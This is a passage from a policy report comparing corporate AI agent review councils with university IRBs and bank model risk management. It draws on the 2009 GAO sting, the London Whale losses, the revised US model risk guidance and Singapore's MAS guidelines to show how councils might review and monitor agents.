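| Members | At least five, including a scientist, a nonscientist and an outsider | No standard; only one of the eight boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues clearly had outsiders |
| Conflicts of interest | Members with a conflict can't take part in the review | Each company sets its own rule |
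| Decision | Majority of those present | Majority, unanimity, consensus or the chair; some councils only advise |
| After a refusal | Written reasons and a chance to respond | Often no published way to appeal |
| Overruling | Officials can block an approved study but can't allow a refused one | Management can usually overrule or disband the council |
| Lighter review | Exempt and expedited categories, set nationally | Risk tiers and pre-approved categories, set by the company |
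| After approval | Yearly review of riskier studies; approval needed for changes | Re-review if the company has set dates or triggers |
| Records | Minutes with votes and reasons, open to federal inspectors | Rarely public |

Councils could borrow an idea from the expedited route and let one specialist approve a low-risk agent but not refuse it. That would prevent one cautious reviewer from ending a project. The specialist could still demand changes that the department can't make, so the department would also need the right to appeal those demands to the full council.

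### What IRBs do with proposals

Institutional review boards rarely reject proposals outright. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a study for the National Institutes of Health in which boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted.

The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises older research that found the same pattern. At 61 institutions in 1974 and 1975, boards changed or asked for more information about half of the projects and approved 44 percent as submitted; the researchers had no data on the rest. In a 1984 study, the board of one teaching hospital received 168 new proposals in a year and disapproved none. It deferred 13, and researchers revised and resubmitted nine of these and dropped the other four. As with councils, the refusal rate does not count projects that were dropped without being refused.

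Committees in other countries work under different rules but also reject few proposals. An Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 proposals (2.4 percent) from 2014 to 2018 and asked for revisions to 45.5 percent, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a Thai committee rejected 2 percent of clinical studies and approved 85 percent with requests for revisions. A Kyrgyz committee rejected none of its 138 applications, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. A 2 percent rejection rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a corporate council approves proposals without scrutiny.

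It matters more whether the changes that review boards request are useful. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 boards at large US medical institutions. In 88 percent of the reviews, the boards asked for changes to the consent form, which tells participants what they are agreeing to. But in half of the reviews, the boards did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits, although the rules require a reasonable balance between them for approval. Some members may have made the comparison privately before the meeting.

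The changes to consent forms may not have helped participants much either. In the 1970s study of 61 institutions, the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Forms are easy to criticise because every member has the text and can suggest better wording. A council could make the same mistake with the scheduling agent if it spent half an hour on the wording of the privacy notice and never asked whether the agent needs permission to email customers.

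Boards can also disagree about the same proposal. In 1982, Goldman and Katz reported sending three flawed proposals to 32 university boards. The 22 that took part reached different judgements, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The chair of one board objected that judging scientific design wasn't an IRB's job. Boards that agreed a consent form was inadequate didn't consistently find the same faults in it. A company with several regional councils could run this test by sending all of them the same proposal.

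### How long reviews take

Several universities publish their review times. Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report* (2024) compares the university's times with the median for accredited research protection programmes. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* gives times for a New York medical school. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives the time within which the board finished three-quarters of its reviews, a stricter measure than a median.

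| Days to finish a review | Full | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited programmes, median, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Indiana University, median, last quarter of fiscal 2024 | 21 | 15.5 | 8 |
| Mount Sinai, median, 2024 | 59 | 62 | Not given |
| Boston University, three-quarters of reviews, third quarter of 2026 | 41 | 11 | 17 |

All of these times are much shorter than the six months FinCo took to review a low-risk agent prototype. However, Indiana University counts only from the day a submission is complete, so its figures leave out any time researchers spend fixing an incomplete form.

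Lighter review isn't always faster. At Mount Sinai, the median expedited review took slightly longer than the median full review, and at Boston University exempt studies took longer than expedited ones. A council that creates a low-risk tier still needs someone with time to handle the cases in it.

Among accredited programmes, the median full review reached a meeting after 14 days and approval after 42. Most of the wait therefore seems to come after the first meeting, presumably while researchers make changes and the board checks them. More frequent meetings would do little to shorten it. A council with the same problem might save more time by telling departments in advance what it usually asks them to change.

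### The 2009 undercover test

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators sought approval in 2008 and 2009 for a study that no board should have approved. They invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of high-risk devices in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. The investigators sent the proposal to three commercial boards, which review research for outside clients.

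One board unanimously approved the study after minor edits, describing it in the minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board didn't check this claim, though a search of the FDA's online database would have found no clearance.

The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of that board later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

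Coast IRB, a board in Colorado, approved the study. The FDA found that Coast had broken several rules, and in April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). It then decided to close and had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards (CenterWatch, *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*).

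The test shows that a board with full legal power to refuse a dangerous study can still approve it because nobody checked one sentence. We can't estimate how often IRBs fail from one approval out of three, because the investigators tried only three boards and picked ones with relatively light paperwork. A company that gives its council test cases could include one that falsely states that the security team has already cleared the agent.

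The investigators also set up a fake IRB with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials that involved invasive surgery. The trials had private funding and didn't involve FDA-regulated products, so the fake board could have let them begin there without registering with any federal agency. HHS registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the invented device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. HHS officials said they didn't check whether such applications were true.

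### Why nobody knows how much safer participants are

GAO's 2023 report found that federal agencies oversee about 2,300 IRBs but inspect few of them. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule averaged seven. At that rate, the HHS office would need more than 200 years to inspect each of the more than 1,600 organisations that run boards reviewing HHS-supported research.

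These inspections check whether boards follow the rules, not whether participants are safer as a result. GAO found no validated measure of safety that an agency could use. Researchers, sponsors and institutions also protect participants, so the board's contribution is hard to isolate.

Serious harm is also rare, which makes improvement hard to detect. Suppose a hypothetical board reviews 200 studies a year, and 1 percent of them cause a serious injury that better review would have prevented. The board would expect two such studies a year, or one if it improved enough to halve the risk. But a board that hadn't improved would still have one or none in about 40 percent of years, so a single good year would be weak evidence of improvement.

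Researchers have mostly studied the aspects of review committees that are easier to observe. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 53 percent of the publications it covered examined how committees were set up and what procedures they followed, and 28 percent examined how long reviews took.

GAO suggested indirect measures, including audits by other boards, mock proposals and surveys of participants. HHS met with experts in 2023 and 2024 to discuss the options but did not adopt a new approach, according to GAO's update on its recommendations. In December 2025, HHS reported that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

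Councils can measure how much harm their requirements prevent more easily than institutional review boards (IRBs) can, because an agent can log everything it does. If a retailer's council requires a person to approve an agent's refunds over $100, the retailer can count how many wrong refunds that person stops. An IRB that asks for a clearer consent form has no comparable record of the injuries it prevented.

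### Could an IRB review agents?

Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people, none of whom considered IRBs sufficient for governing AI. Six named at least one limitation, although the paper's discussion section puts the figure at more than half of the participants. Three of the organisations with an AI review board also involved an IRB, and one of these AI review boards could bring in the IRB's chair as an extra expert.

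IRBs review only research, which the Common Rule defines as systematic work meant to produce generalisable knowledge. A retailer deploys a refund agent to handle refunds, not to produce such knowledge, and usually no federal money is involved. If a hospital used a federal grant to study whether a scheduling agent reduced missed appointments, the study would probably fall under the rules. But once the hospital adopted the agent for everyday use, the IRB would normally have no further role, even though far more patients would then deal with the agent.

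Interviewees also pointed out that data projects are often exempt. Research on existing records can be exempt if the researchers record nothing that identifies anyone. This exemption makes sense if the main danger is to the privacy of the people in the records, but it doesn't protect customers who later deal with an agent built from those records.

The third limitation, that IRBs aren't designed for long-term monitoring, is only partly true. The rules require yearly reviews of riskier studies and advance approval of changes, which is more than many companies require for agents. But yearly reviews are too infrequent for an agent that handles 4,000 refunds a day, and exempt and expedited studies usually don't get them.

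Interviewees said people resent IRBs as obstacles to work. This is a weaker reason to prefer a council, since people will also resent a council that delays launches. In the 1970s study, the boards that asked for the most information or changes tended to be less popular. Another objection was that IRBs follow North American principles that aren't accepted everywhere, which matters more for a company with staff and customers in many countries.

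Under HHS's rules, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. An IRB reviewing a study of an AI customer service agent would therefore consider the risks to people in the study, but not to workers the agent might later replace.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created a separate process, the Ethics and Society Review, for the wider risks that IRBs leave out. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines then works with the researchers to improve the plan. Researchers must complete the process before they can receive the grant.

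The Ethics and Society Review has influence because the grant programme withholds money, although no law requires it to. A company could similarly withhold a project's budget, or an agent's login, until the council has finished its review. Withholding the login is probably better for agents, because a department may already have the money and the council can cancel a login later if the agent changes. Stanford's panel reviews a project before it starts, so it is a poor model for supervising an agent that is already running.

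### Should a council be as independent as an IRB?

The case for independence is that people who want to launch an agent shouldn't be able to overrule the people who check it. A company could copy most of an IRB's design by appointing an outsider, excluding members with a conflict of interest, recording every vote, and forbidding executives to launch an agent the council refused.

The objection is that these rules would have little force without a law behind them. A university can't start ignoring its IRB's refusals, because it has promised the government in writing to follow the rules and would risk its research funding by breaking them. A chief executive who wrote a similar rule for a council could usually delete it when it blocked an important launch. The law also mattered at the private trial site in the 2009 test. Without federal money or an FDA-regulated product, any group that called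 itself an IRB could have approved the surgery.

This objection is largely right about refusals, but design still affects how well a council reviews an agent. Coast IRB had the same legal power as the two boards that spotted the problems, but they asked better questions, and Coast didn't check a basic fact. A company can copy those questions without a law. A rule against overruling the council can also help, even if the chief executive can repeal it. Repealing a written rule to launch one agent is more embarrassing than quietly ignoring advice, especially if the board of directors has to be told.

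Moving the council outside the company wouldn't guarantee independence either. Commercial IRBs are separate from the institutions whose research they review, but they depend on fees from clients who can go elsewhere. They reviewed 25 percent of research on certain new drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. GAO notes that some policymakers worry the profit motive could weaken these reviews. An outside council that a company hired to review its agents would have the same incentive to keep the company happy.

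A rule against overruling the council makes the most sense for agents that can seriously harm people outside the company. If an internal agent summarises documents badly, most of the harm falls on the company, so its executives have good reason to weigh the risk sensibly and advice from the council is probably enough. If an agent wrongly denies patients appointments, most of the harm falls on the patients, who have no say in the launch. IRBs exist because research participants were in a similar position. Executives should be able to stop the appointments agent, but not to launch it if the council refuses.

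## How do councils compare with model risk management in banks?

In model risk management (MRM), objective reviewers test a system in detail before anyone relies on it, a step that many councils lack. Much of MRM would suit agents well, including its inventory, its independent testing and its practice of tracking problems until someone fixes them. But MRM works best on a model that stays the same between tests and makes predictions that can be checked against outcomes. Many agents don't fit that description, and in April 2026 US bank regulators left agents out of their revised guidance on MRM.

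### How a bank manages a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default within a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, describes how a bank would usually handle such a model.

The bank lists the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. The inventory also covers models still in development, so reviewers can learn about a model before anyone has promised a launch date.

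The bank then judges the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions rely on the model, and the bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps it meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for anything that would make it material. Councils use risk tiers in much the same way.

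Validation comes next, with two main checks before the model goes into use. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions make sense. If the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment, a validator should ask how the model would perform in a recession. Validators also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened.

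For example, if the model gives each of 10,000 past borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 percent of cases. A result of 260 would then be very hard to explain by chance. But a recession can make many borrowers default together, so validators also have to judge whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual.

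The guidance lets each bank decide who approves a model. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can start using a model earlier, under what a council would call a conditional approval. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

After approval, the bank keeps checking whether the model performs as expected, and may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it if it doesn't. Good records let the bank track each recommendation, the response to it and any exceptions. Internal audit checks that the whole process works, but generally doesn't repeat the validation.

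Validation and approval are separate jobs in this process, even when the same people do both. If a council relies on documents from the department that wants the agent, it has approvers but no validators.

### Would a council provide effective challenge?

Bank regulators expect model risk management to include "effective challenge". This requires reviewers to have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get it changed. A typical council only partly meets each of these conditions.

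A council's members have broad expertise between them, but they often don't know how to test an agent. A lawyer can judge whether the refund agent's messages comply with consumer law, and a security specialist can judge its permissions, but they may not know whether its test results are good enough to justify letting it handle 4,000 refunds a day. A bank's model validator would rerun the tests, while a council member may see only a summary of them.

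Independence is harder for a council because the business unit usually has a seat. It would help if that member answered questions but did not vote. A less obvious conflict arises if the head of technology has promised the chief executive 100 agents by December, and so has a reason to approve the next one. The agencies mention misaligned incentives between reporting lines as a possible conflict of interest, but they also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the organisation chart. A company too small for a validation department could therefore ask an engineer from another project to test the agent.

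Standing is the condition that councils meet best, at least formally. A council of senior people who can approve or block a deployment can insist on changes, while an advisory council has standing only if executives usually take its advice.

A council has to recognise a serious flaw, raise it despite any conflict of interest, and get it fixed. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each step. If these chances are independent, it gets the flaw fixed only 51 percent of the time. If the council has little influence and the chance at the last step is just 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 13 percent. Perfect expertise would then raise it only to 16 percent, so the company should give the council more power before it hires more experts.

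Most companies would benefit from dividing the work between the council and a tester with no stake in the launch. The tester could provide the expertise and report to the council, which could provide the standing. The finance boards that Hadley and colleagues studied consisted mainly of model risk officers, and they come closest to combining expertise and standing in one body.

### The London Whale

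In 2012, JPMorgan's independent model reviewers approved a faulty model that the business was in a hurry to use. That year, the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One trader in London had taken such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an account of the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

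The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the portfolio would exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. Executives, including the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the limit. Meanwhile, the Chief Investment Office, which ran the portfolio, was pressing for approval of a new VaR model.

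The office started using the new model at the end of January, which cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The office was no longer over the limit, although it had not made the portfolio any safer. Its traders then took much larger positions.

The bank's Model Review Group had approved the model even though it knew that staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand. The office was supposed to automate the process but never did. JPMorgan's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found some evidence that the reviewers had worked faster because of pressure from the office. The task force thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

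One of those flaws was a formula error in the spreadsheet, which measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2 to 2.2 percent, the correct answer is 0.2 divided by 2.1, or about 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet would have given 0.2 divided by 4.2, or about 4.8 percent. The error made prices look half as volatile as they were, which lowered the VaR.

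JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012 and went back to the old one, which raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

A correct VaR model might not have prevented the losses, because managers ignored other warnings too. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April. In February, another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The federal guidance on MRM, SR 11-7, had been in force since April 2011, but describing good review practices couldn't ensure that managers acted on warnings.

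The order of events matters to a council because a department that has just reached a limit has a strong reason to propose a different way of measuring it. Suppose the refund agent keeps reaching its cap of 250 refunds an hour, and the department asks the council to stop counting $20 refunds. Since nine in ten refunds are for $20, the agent could issue about 2,500 refunds an hour before the cap paused it. The new rule might still be sensible, but the council should compare the old and new counts before agreeing.

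The council should also set a date for each promised fix and say what happens if the department misses it. JPMorgan's reviewers could have made their approval expire unless the office automated the spreadsheets by March.

### What changed in the United States

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

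The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift to a more flexible approach and notes that the new definition of "model" is narrower.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies write, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to govern these systems, and a footnote directs each bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls they need. A bank can therefore put an agent through its usual model review, send it to a council or create a new process.

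The guidance covers a loan-scoring model but, oddly, not an agent that reads the score and writes to the customer. It also doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, even if the software can move money. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems with agents themselves.

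CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, told the White House science office in October 2025 that MRM principles should apply to banks' AI and that regulators should clarify how. It wanted practical changes to existing policy, not a complete overhaul. Six months later, the agencies instead said that their MRM guidance didn't cover the newest kinds of AI.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies would issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". By June the request was still only planned, although regulators were already questioning banks privately, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so there are no responses to show what banks want.

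State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued the same month that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

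### A framework for examiners

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns generative AI and agents. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for what regulators previously called AI, so the name doesn't mean that banks are running superhuman systems. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

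The framework's main idea is that controls could be stricter for agents whose failure or misuse could have worse consequences. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 covers neither, but a council that asked about consequences would examine the payments agent more closely.

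Under the OCC framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for, what it may access and do, and when a person must review or suspend it, both before deployment and again after a material change. The bank may also keep a complete inventory and give someone the authority to approve the agent at important stages of its life. The approver could be a council, but the summary doesn't mention a requirement to have one.

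According to the same summary, some MRM principles may be useful for agents, but banks may need to adapt them. How often and how much a bank tests an agent, and how independent the testers are, could depend on the possible harm, how fast the agent changes, how much its answers vary and whether the bank relies on a supplier's continuously updated model.

The framework is for bank examiners and doesn't set rules for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Many probably will anyway, since it contains the points an examiner may raise. It could also strengthen the case of a council member who asks for an inventory or a shutdown test, because the bank's supervisor may ask for the same thing.

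### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, put AI agents and older models under the same guidelines. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS issued them on October 7, 2026, and that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes agents.

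The guidelines set out what MAS expects of firms, while the MindForge toolkit offers practical help and SAFR is only a proposal. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. The US OCC, by contrast, says its framework creates no expectations for banks.

To give firms time to prepare, MAS will apply its expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. A bank that launches an agent today could therefore run it for almost two years before the life cycle expectations apply. MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

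CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or runs it. A council at a bank in Singapore would therefore have good reason to insist on access to an agent supplier's test results and logs.

It is less clear whether MAS still wants firms to have something like a review council. Its November 2025 draft called for cross-functional committees. The summary of the final version that Tan reports makes the board and senior management responsible for oversight, with clear accountabilities, and does not mention such committees. The four points that MAS highlighted are too brief to show whether the detailed text kept them. Firms may apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks, so a small firm with two simple agents would have a good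 argument for not having a committee anyway.

New guidelines may also change less than MAS hopes, because firms can know that a standard applies to AI and still not act on it, as APRA found in Australia.

### Which parts of MRM work for agents?

The table compares the loan model with the refund agent.

| Part of MRM | Loan model | Refund agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the model and its use | Also needs to list tools, permissions and the underlying model | Yes |
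| Independent testing | Someone other than the developer checks the model | Someone outside the refunds department tests the agent | Yes |
| Tracked findings | Each problem stays open until someone deals with it | The same | Yes |
| A stable model | Usually changes when the bank changes it | May change when the supplier or the department changes it | Often not |
| A measurable target | The borrower defaults or doesn't | Someone has to decide whether the refund was right | Only partly |
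| Periodic validation | Can be enough if conditions change slowly | Can miss changes between tests | Not by itself |

An inventory may be even more useful for agents than for older models. The agencies recommend looking at the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. Many agents have a more basic overlap because they run on the same language model. A council that reviews one proposal at a time can easily miss the combined risk.

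Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, three or more agents will fail in the same month less than 1 percent of the time. If all the faults come from one shared model, all 20 agents will fail together in one month out of 50, on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the company could lose its refunds, scheduling and customer service on the same day. An inventory that records each agent's underlying model would let the council see which agents could fail together and perhaps require a backup for the most important ones.

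Independent testing also applies to agents that a company buys. Banks use models whose suppliers won't reveal the code or data, and the agencies still recommend validating them. A bank can examine what the supplier discloses, then compare the model's output with real results. A retailer could similarly use its own past refund claims to test a supplier's refund agent.

Conditions on an approval would be harder to forget if councils tracked them as findings, each with an owner, a due date and a record of whether anyone had checked it. One of the finance boards that Hadley and colleagues studied already counted overdue findings. For an agent, the company can also make a permission expire on the due date. If the refunds department hasn't fixed its logging by June 1, for example, the agent can't pay refunds until the logging is fixed.

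Outcomes analysis is harder to transfer. The loan model predicts an event that either happens or doesn't, so the bank eventually learns how accurate it was. With a refund, the customer keeps the money whether or not the claim was genuine, and customers rarely report refunds they shouldn't have received. The retailer therefore has to have staff review a sample of the agent's decisions and judge what it should have done.

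A sample also gives only a rough answer. If staff review 400 refunds and find four mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent. At 4,000 refunds a day, that is between 12 and 100 wrong refunds. Staff may also disagree about difficult claims, which makes the estimate less certain. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. A sample of 400 refunds would probably miss such events.

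A more basic problem with periodic validation is that the agent that passed may no longer be the one in use. Suppose validation takes six weeks, and every eight weeks the supplier replaces the underlying model for all customers at once. An unvalidated version would then be in use for six weeks out of every eight. Rerunning a standard set of tests within hours of each update would shorten the time each new version is in use without any checks.

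Under SR 26-2, using a model before validation is an exception for cases such as an urgent business need. For an agent that changes every few weeks, such use could easily become routine. A council that accepts this should keep the temporary controls (the refund limit, the hourly cap and the close monitoring) in place for as long as the agent runs.
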